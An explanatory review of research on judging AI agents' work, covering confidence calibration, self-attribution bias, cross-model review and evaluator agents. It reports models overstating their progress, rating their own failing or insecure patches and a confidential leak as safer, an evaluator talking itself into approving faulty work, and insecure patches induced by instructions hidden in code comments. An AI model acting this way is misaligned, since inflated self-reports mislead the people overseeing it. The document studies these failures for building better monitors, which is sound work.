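In software tasks, it is hard to tell which part of a model's judgment is wrong, because nobody can directly observe how correct an unfinished patch is. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used a simulated home, where each task is a set of conditions that the simulator can check at any moment, such as holding the key or having the television on.

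The experiment covered eight models: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Each attempted the same 100 tasks, which ranged from waving a hand to sequences like washing one's face and then eating bread. The agent saw a first-person image and a text record of its own state and the objects in view. It had at most 15 rounds per task, and fewer on the simpler ones.

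Before acting in each round, the agent reported which requirements it had met, whether its last action had made progress, changed nothing or set it back, and which requirements it expected to have met by the end. It gave a confidence for each answer. In about half the runs, the simulator also caused a failure without an error message, such as stopping a walk early, ignoring a command to open a door, or making the agent drop what it was holding.

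The models judged their current progress less accurately as the runs went on. In the late stage, all eight overestimated how much of the task they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. The researchers suggest this is because the question gets harder. Early in a run, "nothing yet" is usually the right answer. Later, the agent has to check whether its new actions worked and whether the conditions it met earlier still hold. Seven models lowered their confidence in the later stages, but by less than their accuracy fell. Gemini's confidence stayed at 96% to 97% throughout.

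When judging single steps, the models often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol classify these false reports by cause. Acting on the wrong object accounted for 71% of Luna's and 67% of DeepSeek's. In one case, the agent had to eat bread but picked up and ate an eggplant, then reported progress with 96% confidence. In 54% of Terra's false reports, the agent acted on something relevant to the task, but a prerequisite was missing or the action fell short of what the task required. In other false reports, the models counted preparations as progress, such as opening a cabinet to look inside, or gave credit again for a condition that already held.

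The models also missed regressions. After the simulator made one agent drop its bread, the agent concluded from its empty hand that it had finished eating, although the bread was visible on the floor and the text record showed that the agent was as hungry as before. DeepSeek correctly reported progress when it picked up a mop, then reported no change when the mop fell, with 99% confidence both times. It had detected that the mopping failed but not that it no longer had the mop.

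These errors carry over into the success forecast. When a model reported false progress and changed its forecast in the same round, the share of requirements it expected to meet rose by 31 points on average, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points. False progress also raised confidence in forecasts that stayed the same, though by less than real progress did. A critic that bases its forecast on its own account of earlier steps could make the same error.

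*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in a larger test using two other home simulators. It gave ten models 870 household tasks in which only images showed whether an action had worked. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, completed 42.1% of the tasks, compared with 95.4% for humans. During the run, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions about the state of objects, the effect of the last action and which requirements were still unmet. The models answered 38.6% to 67.8% correctly, depending on the model and the simulator, while humans answered about 97% correctly. Guessing would score 25% to 50%, since each question had two to four options.

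Models that completed more tasks didn't always judge their own work better. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed the second-largest share of tasks but scored lowest on the questions. This comparison is rough because each model's questions depended on what it did.

Wei and colleagues also measured how much the misjudgments hurt performance. When they told the agent after each action whether the action had worked as intended, success rose by 6.8 points for GPT-6 Astra and by up to 12.4 points for the other models. A correct description of every visible object added only 2.1 to 3.6 points. The two kinds of help contain different information, so the gains don't measure how weak each ability is, but they suggest that reliably knowing whether the last action worked would help these agents a lot.

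The agents were also poor at judging when they had finished. In 30% to 55% of failed runs, the agent stopped with requirements still unmet. In others, it met every requirement at some point but kept working, and sometimes undid its own work. Stopping at the right moment would have raised success by as much as 9.0 to 11.7 points.

### What stated confidence can still do

Before acting in the simulated home, the eight models generally expected to meet nearly all the requirements. They lowered these forecasts towards the real outcome as the run went on. All eight judged the result more accurately after the run than before it, though still too favourably.

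The improvement came from a small number of revisions. Models changed their forecasts between rounds only 12.5% of the time, but when they did, accuracy rose by 36 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model. Each run has one final outcome, so the old and new forecasts can't both be right, and a gain this large means that revisions usually replaced a wrong forecast with a correct one. The models' main fault was revising too rarely. Of the forecasts they didn't change, 91% still predicted complete success.

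The models' confidence also helped distinguish their correct judgments from their incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues calculated an AUROC that measures how often a model was more confident in a correct judgment than in an incorrect one from the same run. The AUROC in the software studies instead compared successful runs with failed ones. In Yang and colleagues' measure, a confident and correct prediction that the agent will miss a requirement counts in the model's favour.

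| Model | AUROC: current progress | AUROC: effect of last step | AUROC: forecast | Forecast ECE, raw → recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.35 → 0.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.27 → 0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.19 → 0.08 |
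| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 → 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 → 0.08 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.33 → 0.04 |

Most of the models were fairly good at assigning lower confidence to their wrong progress judgments than to their correct ones. They were worse at this when judging the effects of single steps, where Gemini did no better than chance. Timing may explain some of the models' success. Forecasts tend to be wrong early and right late, so a model whose confidence simply rose with each round would score well on them.

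The last column shows the effect of a simple recalibration. Yang and colleagues replaced each stated confidence q with

q̃ = σ(a · logit(q) + b), with a ≥ 0,

where logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q)) and σ is the inverse function, which turns the result back into a probability. The number b shifts all the answers up or down, and a stretches or compresses them. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, for example, a stated 95% becomes 62% and a stated 70% becomes 36%. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each model and type of judgment, using four fifths of the tasks, and tested the result on the remaining fifth. ECE fell for every model and every type of judgment.

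After this correction, a supervisor can set a meaningful threshold, such as rechecking any judgment with less than a 60% chance of being right. The correction will probably have to be refitted when the tasks change, and like any rescaling, it can't improve the ranking. Gemini's ECE for step judgments fell from 0.20 to 0.0003, but only because the recalibrated answers all ended up in a single group, whose average matched Gemini's overall accuracy.

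### When more evidence helps

In both the study of software tasks and the study of the simulated home, the models started out too optimistic, and their average forecast moved towards the true success rate. Individual forecasts improved in the home, where revisions usually corrected a mistake, but not on the software tasks, where the models became more doubtful about all the runs.

The most likely reason is that the agent could see more of what determined success in the home. The instruction states the requirements there, and the agent gets a new image and an updated text record each round, so it can tell whether it is holding the mop if it looks carefully. On SWE-bench Pro, hidden tests decide the outcome, and a longer trajectory mainly gives the critic more of the agent's own reasoning and edits, which can look equally convincing whether the patch is right or wrong.

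The tasks also differ in what remains uncertain near the end. By the last rounds of a household task, little can still change, so predicting the outcome is almost the same as reporting the present state. With a finished patch, the main uncertainty is still whether the work is correct. Even when given the complete patch, GPT-5.2-Codex was little better than chance at ranking good work above bad.

The form of the question may also affect accuracy. Yang and colleagues asked the working agent to name specific requirements, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole set matched. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent for one overall probability. A model can check a list of requirements one item at a time, but may base a single probability on a general impression.

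The two studies have no models in common, so newer models could explain some of the difference. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because GPT-6 Astra, one of the newer models, still got about a third or more of the questions wrong when it had to judge its household tasks from images alone.

Evidence from a text game weakly supports the same conclusion. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to keep a list of claims about the game world, such as where an object is, and to label each on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". Another language model decided which claims were true, and the paper scored the labels with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (lower is better). The score fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over 14 steps, which is still worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would get. The scoring also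 counted "unknown" as a probability of zero, which penalises an honest "unknown" about a true claim, so some of the improvement may only reflect the agent using that label less.

For the agent with the calendar bug, this suggests asking for a forecast right after it runs a test or prints the function's output, when it has a result it can check. If it has only reread its own edits, a more confident forecast deserves little weight.

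## Choosing who does the judging

At step 40 of the calendar bug task, a critic has to judge the run. The simplest choice is to ask the agent itself, in the conversation where it has been working. The developer can also show the record to a fresh copy of the same model or to a different model. The developer can give any of these critics tools to start the calendar program, enter an event for 10:00 Indian time and look at the result.

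| Critic | What it sees | What it costs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, in its own conversation | Everything so far, including its own reasoning | Little, because the model has already processed the conversation | Faults in its own work, which it rates too kindly |
| The same model in a fresh context | Only what the developer passes on | Reading that material again | Errors that come from gaps in the model's knowledge |
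| A different model | Only what the developer passes on | The same reading, at the other model's price | Faults the first model would have caught, and most faults if it is weak |
| A critic that can run tests or use the product | Also how the product behaves | A working copy, plus time and tokens for every test | Features it doesn't try and qualities it can't perceive |

### The same patch in two places

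When an agent reviews a patch in the conversation where it wrote it, the patch appears in one of the model's own turns, whereas in a fresh context it appears in a user's turn. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that this difference alone can change the verdict. The paper defines self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model itself took it.

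In one test, GPT-5 wrote patches for SWE-bench issues and rated their correctness on a ten-point scale, and the official tests showed which patches worked. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when GPT-5 rated the patches in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in one of its earlier turns, and 0.89 when it wrote the patch and the rating in a single response. If each working patch is paired with each failing one, GPT-5 misranked about 1 pair in 100 in a fresh context and 11 in 100 in a single response. Without a fresh context, ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones.

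Just telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. The researchers showed models identical insecure patches in a fresh context and told each model that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't name an author. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other across the three conditions. A larger reasoning budget also didn't consistently reduce the bias when Claude Sonnet 4 rated the security risk of code.

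In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but at 0 when it judged the leak as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. In another test, the researchers led models to write insecure patches by hiding instructions in code comments. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when judging it as its own work.

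In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex also reviewed finished patches in a separate context, but its AUROC was 0.58, far below the 0.99 in the newer experiment. Their tasks were harder, and the failing patches in the newer experiment were probably much easier to recognise. A fresh context removes one source of error, but the reviewer can still miss a subtle bug. Khullar and colleagues also used short exchanges with simple prompts, so the size of the bias after an agent has worked for a hundred steps is unknown.

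### Why fixed examples flatter a critic

Developers usually test a critic on a fixed set of examples, often written by people or other models, because they have to label these only once. Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias often vanishes on examples the critic did not write, even when they appear in the conversation as though it had. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches presented this way, the AUROC was 0.99 whether the patch was in the same response or an earlier turn. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that a follow-up question in the same conversation works as well as a fresh context. When GPT-5 judged its own patches, the AUROC was 0.89 for patches in the same response and 0.92 for patches in an earlier turn.

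The error also affects any threshold the developer sets. Suppose the failing patches in the test set get an average rating of 5, and the developer lets the agent submit anything rated 7 or higher. If the bias adds two points to the agent's own failing patches, the average failing patch gets submitted. The developer can avoid this by testing the critic on work that the same model has just produced, in the prompt format that the real system will use.

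The weaker arrangement is tempting because it takes less computation. When the critic's question continues the agent's conversation, the system can reuse the stored computation for everything the model has already read. A critic with a fresh context has to process the record from the start, and the extra computation adds up if it checks a long run every ten steps.

### Errors that a model corrects only for others

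A related weakness appears while a model is still writing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, then let the model continue. If a model finds the right answer in the first case but not in the second, it had the knowledge to correct the error and didn't use it. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

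blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error).

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, on tests ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models on which the experiment could be run.

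Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data, in which writers almost never stop to correct themselves. Reasoning models, whose training includes many such corrections, showed little or no blind spot, and one did slightly better on its own errors than on the user's. Most current agents reason before they act, so their blind spot is probably smaller than 64.5%. Self-attribution bias persists in reasoning models, which is consistent with this result because rating finished work is a different task from continuing an answer.

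The planted errors also make the problem look larger than it is in ordinary use. Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may not have known enough to catch the rest.

### How much a fresh copy finds

Separating the critic from the conversation helps less with finding errors than with rating the work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them and was scored on F1, which combines the share of reported errors that match planted ones with the share of planted errors found.

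| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, only the finished piece | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh session did slightly better than the first review in the original session, but chance could explain the difference. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage, which disappeared after Song excluded one run whose records were impossible to verify. The fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the original session, where the first review was still visible. The second review's reports were also less precise than the first's. Critics that return every ten steps and read their own earlier feedback may have the same problem, although two reviews of a short document are only weak evidence of this.

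The two sets of results are compatible if a model in its own conversation still notices faults but judges them more leniently. It would then find about as many faults but approve the work more often. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

### When a different model helps

A fresh copy has the same knowledge and habits as the agent. If the agent wrongly assumes that a library function rounds to the nearest minute, the copy will probably make the same mistake, but a different model may not.

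The broadest evidence comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 models on nine sets of problems such as mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. One model solved a problem and another accepted or rejected the answer. They measured the verifier's gain as

gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

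If a model gets 60% of problems right and 75% of the answers a verifier accepts are right, the gain from verification is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model verified its own answers, larger when the verifier was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. Gains were smaller when the two models' answers were more similar. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

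One possible reason is that strong models already check their work as they go, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. All of this evidence concerns single answers to problems with a known solution, so it only indirectly supports using a different critic for agents.

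*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added three outside reviewers to the experiment with planted errors. A review by a fresh copy of Claude Opus 4.6 and a review by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7%. But GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference was within the noise. The comparison also uses one of the better runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

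On code, a fresh copy of Claude did better than GPT-5.4, an outside reviewer, with an F1 of 40.7% to 37.2%. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 led by 42.1% to 24.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, scored 24.0% overall, below Claude's review of its own work in the original session. A weak critic is therefore a poor substitute unless someone has trained it for the job. Outside reviewers can also raise false alarms because their knowledge differs. Song classified about 9% of their unmatched reports as products of the reviewer's own assumptions. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist.

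For most agents, a fresh context is the sensible minimum. A second model of similar strength is worth adding when a missed fault would have serious consequences. Kaddour and colleagues found that reviewers were also too optimistic about other models' patches, so the second model still needs to be calibrated.

### Letting the critic use the product

All the critics so far only read the work, so they could be wrong about what it does. Running the work gives a critic new evidence, which may matter more than which model does the reading. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. It reports that a GPT-5 reviewer that could read the whole code base and run code caught more critical faults, and raised fewer false alarms, than one that saw only the changed lines.

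The reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model with different tasks, yet the reviews are useful. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex writes by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. The reviewer also found a large share of the known serious faults with a small fraction of the tokens that the agent used to write the code. It did worse on code written by Codex than on code written by people, particularly when it could use few tokens. This is only weak evidence that the model has trouble finding its own mistakes, because the faults in the two sets may differ in difficulty.

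Tests run from the command line miss much of what a user would notice. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, adds an agent that opens the finished application in a browser and tries to complete ordinary workflows. This catches unreachable buttons, dialogs that don't work, and changes that the server stores but the screen never shows. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents search an application for bugs and repair them, the verifier can't see the source code. It follows written instructions, such as to share a board and log in as a second user, each with explicit conditions for passing and failing.

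A critic in a live run rarely has such instructions and must decide for itself what to try. It can also misread what it sees. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) points out that agents built to complete tasks in an interface assume that the application works, so when a button does nothing, they blame their own click and try again. A critic needs to consider that the button may be broken. The same paper notes that benchmarks which use agents to grade websites have not measured how reliable those graders are.

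### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran, a developer at Anthropic, is the most detailed public account of a critic that uses the product. It describes a system of three agents that builds complete web applications from a request of one to four sentences. A planner expands the request into a product specification but leaves out the technical details, because a mistake in them would spread through everything built on them. A generator then writes the application one feature at a time, and an evaluator judges each stage.

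Before each stage, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator objects to weak tests, excessive scope and missing edge cases, according to *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), an account of the same system by two of Rajasekaran's colleagues. The two agents exchange files until they agree on what "done" means, and the generator writes no code before then. For one level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria. Agreeing on the criteria first gives the evaluator a standard that it can't quietly lower to fit the result.

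The evaluator then operates the running application through Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser. It clicks through the interface and checks the server and the database. It grades the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The stage fails if any grade is below its threshold, so good visual design can't compensate for a feature that doesn't work. When a stage fails, the generator gets a detailed list of faults.

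The evaluator described faults in enough detail that they could be repaired without further investigation. In a program for making video games, for example, dragging the mouse was supposed to fill a rectangle with tiles, but tiles appeared only where the drag began and ended. The evaluator reported this and added that the code contained a function for filling the area, but releasing the mouse button didn't trigger it properly.

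The evaluator was less strict at first. In early runs it tested superficially, and when it did find real faults, it reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments that a person would have made differently, and rewrote the prompt to address them. The grades seemed reasonable only after several rounds, and even then the evaluator missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. A separate critic thus starts out lenient too, but Rajasekaran argues for separation because making a standalone evaluator skeptical proved much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

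Rajasekaran tested what the full system added by giving the same request for a game maker to that system and to a single agent, both built on Claude Opus 4.5.

| Set-up | Duration | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | The editor looked plausible, but the game didn't respond to input |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 | The game was playable, with rough physics and a wall that blocked the player |

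In this comparison, one developer ran each system once and judged the results. The full system took 18 times as long and cost 22 times as much. It also had a planner, which turned the request into 16 features. A single agent with the same specification and $200 to spend might also have produced a working game, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

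Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a product based on the same separation. The developer writes a list of criteria, and a separate grader checks the agent's output against them, returning the output to the agent if something is wrong. The grader works in its own context and can't see the agent's reasoning, according to *Outcomes*, Anthropic's guide to the feature. When Anthropic compared the feature with an ordinary prompting loop, the success rate was as much as 10 points higher, and the hardest tasks benefited most.

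### Why the evaluator moved to the end

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran removed parts of the system one at a time to see which were still needed. The new model could build coherently for more than two hours without dividing the work into stages, so Rajasekaran dropped them. After that change, the evaluator judged the whole application once the generator finished, and the generator used the feedback for another round of building.

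A request for a music production program shows how this worked. The first build took 2 hours and 7 minutes and cost $71.08. The evaluator then found that several central features were only for show. For example, the user couldn't move audio clips along the timeline. After a second build, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The whole run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70. The three evaluations cost $10.39, about 8% of the total, while the two rounds of rebuilding cost $42.77. A budget for a critic should therefore include the rebuilding it prompts as well as the evaluations.

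The program also showed a limit of this kind of critic. The evaluator could set a tempo and write a melody, but it couldn't hear the result. Prabaker and Wilson report that listeners thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth using when the model can't reliably do a task alone. The applications were at the limit of what Opus 4.5 could do, and the evaluator caught important faults at every stage. Opus 4.6 could often do the same kind of work without help, so checking that work became overhead, though the evaluator still helped with the parts that remained difficult. The larger gains on hard problems in Anthropic's product tests fit this conclusion.

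Stronger models should therefore need fewer routine checks on a given task, but developers also give them longer and harder tasks, where the evaluator may become useful again. If the evaluator runs only at the end, the generator can build for two hours on a mistake that an earlier check would have caught. Rajasekaran didn't run the same request with both schedules, so it is unknown which would have cost less. A developer who switches to a new model has to test again whether the evaluator helps and how often to run it.

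## What the critique should examine and say

A critique of a live run goes straight into the agent's context, and the agent often acts on it in its next step. A vague critique interrupts the agent without helping it, and a confident but wrong one can disrupt a run that was going well. The developer therefore has to decide what the critic checks, how much detail it gives and whether it may tell the agent exactly what to do.

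### One critique, step by step

Published systems differ in detail, but most of their parts fit into one procedure:

1. Collect the task, the steps so far and any earlier critiques. If the record is too long, keep the task and the most recent steps.
2. Restate the goal and the number of steps left. If the agent and the critic agreed at the start on what "done" means, use those criteria.
3. Find the claims that the agent's plan depends on, and check them by running a test or opening a file. A critic without tools can still look for the observation behind each claim.
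4. Name the most serious fault and cite the steps that show it.
5. Give a verdict, such as "on track" or "needs correction".
6. Send the agent one or two sentences of guidance, or nothing if the run is on track, since needless interruptions can do harm.

At step 40 of the calendar task, a critic that follows this procedure might write:

> The goal is for an event entered for 10:00 Indian time to appear at 10:00, and 61 steps remain. The fault is repetition. The test has returned 10:30 after each of the five edits to the time-zone function, and a rerun gives the same result. No step has shown what the function returns. The verdict is that the work needs correction. The guidance is to find out first where the extra half hour comes in, and not to edit this function again without evidence that it is wrong.

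A poor critique of the same 39 steps might read:

> The agent has made good progress so far. It understands the time-zone code and is close to a fix, but the function probably still misreads the minutes in "+5:30". The next steps are to replace the line that parses the offset with a regular expression, add tests for Nepal and Newfoundland, tidy up the function and run the full test suite.

Nothing in the record supports "close to a fix", and the diagnosis repeats the agent's untested assumption. Because the critique dictates an edit, the agent will probably make it, which would be its sixth change to a function that was correct all along. The praise is useless too. The critic prompt in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) forbids praise and allows only one or two high-level suggestions. However, that critic also sees the official score, which a critic in a live run doesn't have.

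### A critic that gives directions

The critic that Gandhi and colleagues built follows most of this procedure, but it only reads the run and can't test anything. It checks for 12 kinds of error every 5 or 10 steps.

| Group | Errors |
|---|---|
| Specification | Breaking the task's requirements; acting outside the assigned role; repeating finished steps; carrying on after the task is done |
| Reasoning | Misunderstanding the problem; choosing the wrong tool; inventing facts or tool output; missing or misreading information |
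| Coordination | Drifting away from the task; pursuing a goal that doesn't serve it; forgetting earlier findings; checking the work inadequately |

For each error it finds, the critic writes one sentence of evidence and one on how to recover. It then rates the run as on track, needing correction or needing critical intervention, and adds one or two sentences of overall guidance. Under its prompt, the critic must assume the run is on track unless it sees clear evidence of a problem. It may call for critical intervention only if a bad edit has broken a source file or the agent has repeated exactly the same action three or more times.

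The critic must not write commands or code, or even suggest where in the code to look. The trained critics have 4 or 8 billion parameters and are smaller than the agents they advise, so the agent is probably the better programmer, and a critic that prescribes edits could replace the agent's good reasoning with worse.

Cutting steps from the middle of an overlong run can hide a pattern from the critic. In the calendar run, the cut could remove the test results from the first few edits but keep the fifth edit, and the critic would no longer see that the agent is repeating itself. Earlier critiques can preserve such facts if they quoted the evidence and were not cut themselves.

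Once an agent passes step 100 of its 150-step limit, the system adds a note to the critic's prompt with the number of steps used and a warning that unsubmitted work will be lost. The note also includes an instruction to recommend submission if the agent has made changes that address the issue or seems stuck in a loop. This makes sense on a benchmark, where a wrong patch scores no worse than no patch. Outside a benchmark, somebody has to review the patch, so a critic should be slower to recommend submitting doubtful work.

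### Training the small critics

Small models are poor critics without training. Only 43.4% of the untrained Qwen3-8B's critiques followed the required format, and 19.3% contained invented commands. When the model reported an error, the error was nearly always inadequate checking (330 of 354 reports), and its advice was to run the test script. In one run where the agent had no such script, it stopped reviewing its own work and submitted a corrupted file.

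Gandhi and colleagues first trained the small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to reproduce critiques written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They ran two coding agents on 500 practice tasks and had Opus write a critique every five steps. They kept critiques from failed runs too, reasoning that the outcome depends more on the agent than on the critic. After this training, 85.8% of the 8B critic's outputs had the right format and none contained invented commands.

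The trained critic was better at naming errors than at giving guidance. Another model judged a sample of 132 critiques and found 67% of Opus's guidance both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the trained critic's. Another 53% of the trained critic's guidance was roughly right but too vague, and 18% was wrong.

A second stage of training addressed this. At each stop, the 4B critic wrote ten critiques, and Opus picked the best and worst based on correctness and clarity. The researchers then trained the critic on these picks with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text and less likely to write the rejected text. They didn't have the computing power to do the same for the 8B critic.

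### Results on six agents

The table gives the share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each agent solved and the share of runs in which it submitted a patch. It shows results for the best trained critic for each agent, which is the 8B model for GLM-4.7-Flash and o3-mini, and the 4B model trained in both stages for the others.

| Agent | Solved: no critic | Solved: untrained 4B critic | Solved: trained critic | Submitted: no critic → untrained → trained |
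|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 75% → 90% → 69% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 93% → 100% → 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 58% → 99% → 100% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 37.6% | 36% → 70% → 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 95% → 100% → 99% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 29.4% | 99% → 100% → 100% |

The trained critics added between 5.6 and 16.0 percentage points, and each of the six gains is very unlikely to be due to chance. The untrained critic added less than two points for three agents and made GPT-OSS-120B worse. The critics' results are slightly inflated because the researchers report the better of two intervals for each configuration on the same tasks. In a smaller test on 300 tasks in other programming languages, both Qwen agents gained 2.0 points, although the critic was trained only on Python runs.

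None of these agents solved more than 22% of the tasks alone, so a critic had many failures to work on. The experiment doesn't show whether a small critic could help an agent built on a leading model, whose mistakes may be harder to recognise.

Claude Opus 4.6 was a much better critic than the small models. It raised the share of tasks solved from 8.8% to 26.8% for Qwen3-32B and from 20.0% to 38.2% for Qwen3-Next. It also raised Qwen3-32B's cost per task from $0.05 to $0.28, or from about $0.57 to $1.04 per solved task. With the trained 8B critic, the two Qwen agents cost only $0.03 to $0.04 per task, including the critic. Qwen3-Next cost $0.08 per task without a critic, so the trained critic saved money by helping it finish in fewer steps.

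### Advice or answers

Opus helped even more when Gandhi and colleagues let it include commands and code in its critiques. Qwen3-32B then solved 40.6% of the tasks and Qwen3-Next solved 48.0%. To see why, the researchers compared critiques with submitted patches on 50 tasks. When Opus gave detailed critiques every five steps, the agent copied more than 30% of its patch from the critic in 23 of the 50 tasks, compared with one task when the critiques were high-level.

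Much of the extra gain therefore came from Opus doing the task through the agent. This worked when Opus gave a single correct fix. In one run, though, it suggested either changing existing code or adding a new class. The agent chose the new class and wrote 46 lines around it, but the patch failed. The experiment leaves out the obvious alternative of having Opus do the whole task itself, which might be simpler and more successful than having it instruct a weaker model.

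The evidence for high-level guidance is thin for small critics. An 8B critic trained on Opus's detailed critiques raised the two Qwen agents to 12.6% and 24.6%, while one trained on high-level critiques raised them to 13.8% and 25.2%. These differences are six and three tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance.

The trained critic's best interventions were also more specific than its instructions allowed. In one run, the agent kept adding a method to a file with a command that inserted duplicates. The critic detected the repetition and advised rewriting the file another way, and the agent submitted a correct patch ten steps later. In another run, the agent couldn't run anything because a software package was missing. The critic advised working around the package or reading the source code, and named a file and line as the likely location of the fault. The agent submitted a correct patch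 five steps later. The researchers chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how often such specific advice is right.

Even a sensible critique may have no effect. In one run, the critic intervened 13 times. At steps 60 and 100, it told the agent that it was stuck in a loop viewing the same code, and both times pointed it to the same method. The agent had stopped acting on the advice, and the critic should have changed its message instead of repeating it.

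### How much comes from the reminder

The agent also benefits from the critic's reminder to submit before the steps run out and from a stronger model's knowledge. Gandhi and colleagues didn't test an agent that received only the reminder, but the submission rates give some indication of its effect.

The reminder can't explain much of the gain for GPT-OSS-120B or o3-mini, because both submitted a patch in at least 95% of runs without any critic. Qwen3-32B submitted less often with the trained critic and still solved more tasks. The reminder could explain more of the gain for GLM-4.7-Flash, which submitted a patch in only 36% of runs without a critic. The untrained critic, which had the same reminder in its prompt, raised that share to 70% and produced about half of the 16-point gain. For GPT-OSS-20B, the untrained critic produced about a third of the gain. These fractions are only a rough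 guide to the reminder's effect, because the untrained critic's bad advice may have cancelled some of the benefit.

A reminder can be very effective without a critic. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents brief advice at the start on how to use their budget, then showed them after every result how many tool calls they had used and had left. They tested this on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Flash, in the same agent software as Gandhi and colleagues.

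| Limit on tool calls | Solved without the counter | Solved with the counter |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

With a limit of 50, the agent used about 46 calls per task with or without the counter, so it gained 18.6 points by using its calls better. The benefit was smaller with the looser limit. On web searches, agents tended to stop too early, with most of their budget unused, and the counter also improved their results slightly.

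*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) added a similar count of commands used, because without one its agents tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. A counter takes almost no computation, so a developer should add one before adding a critic. A fair test of the critic would use an agent that already has the counter as the baseline.

### Whether the critic has to be stronger

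The trained critics also benefited from Opus's knowledge. They improved the two Qwen agents about a third as much as Opus itself did, and the study has no comparable critic trained without a strong teacher.

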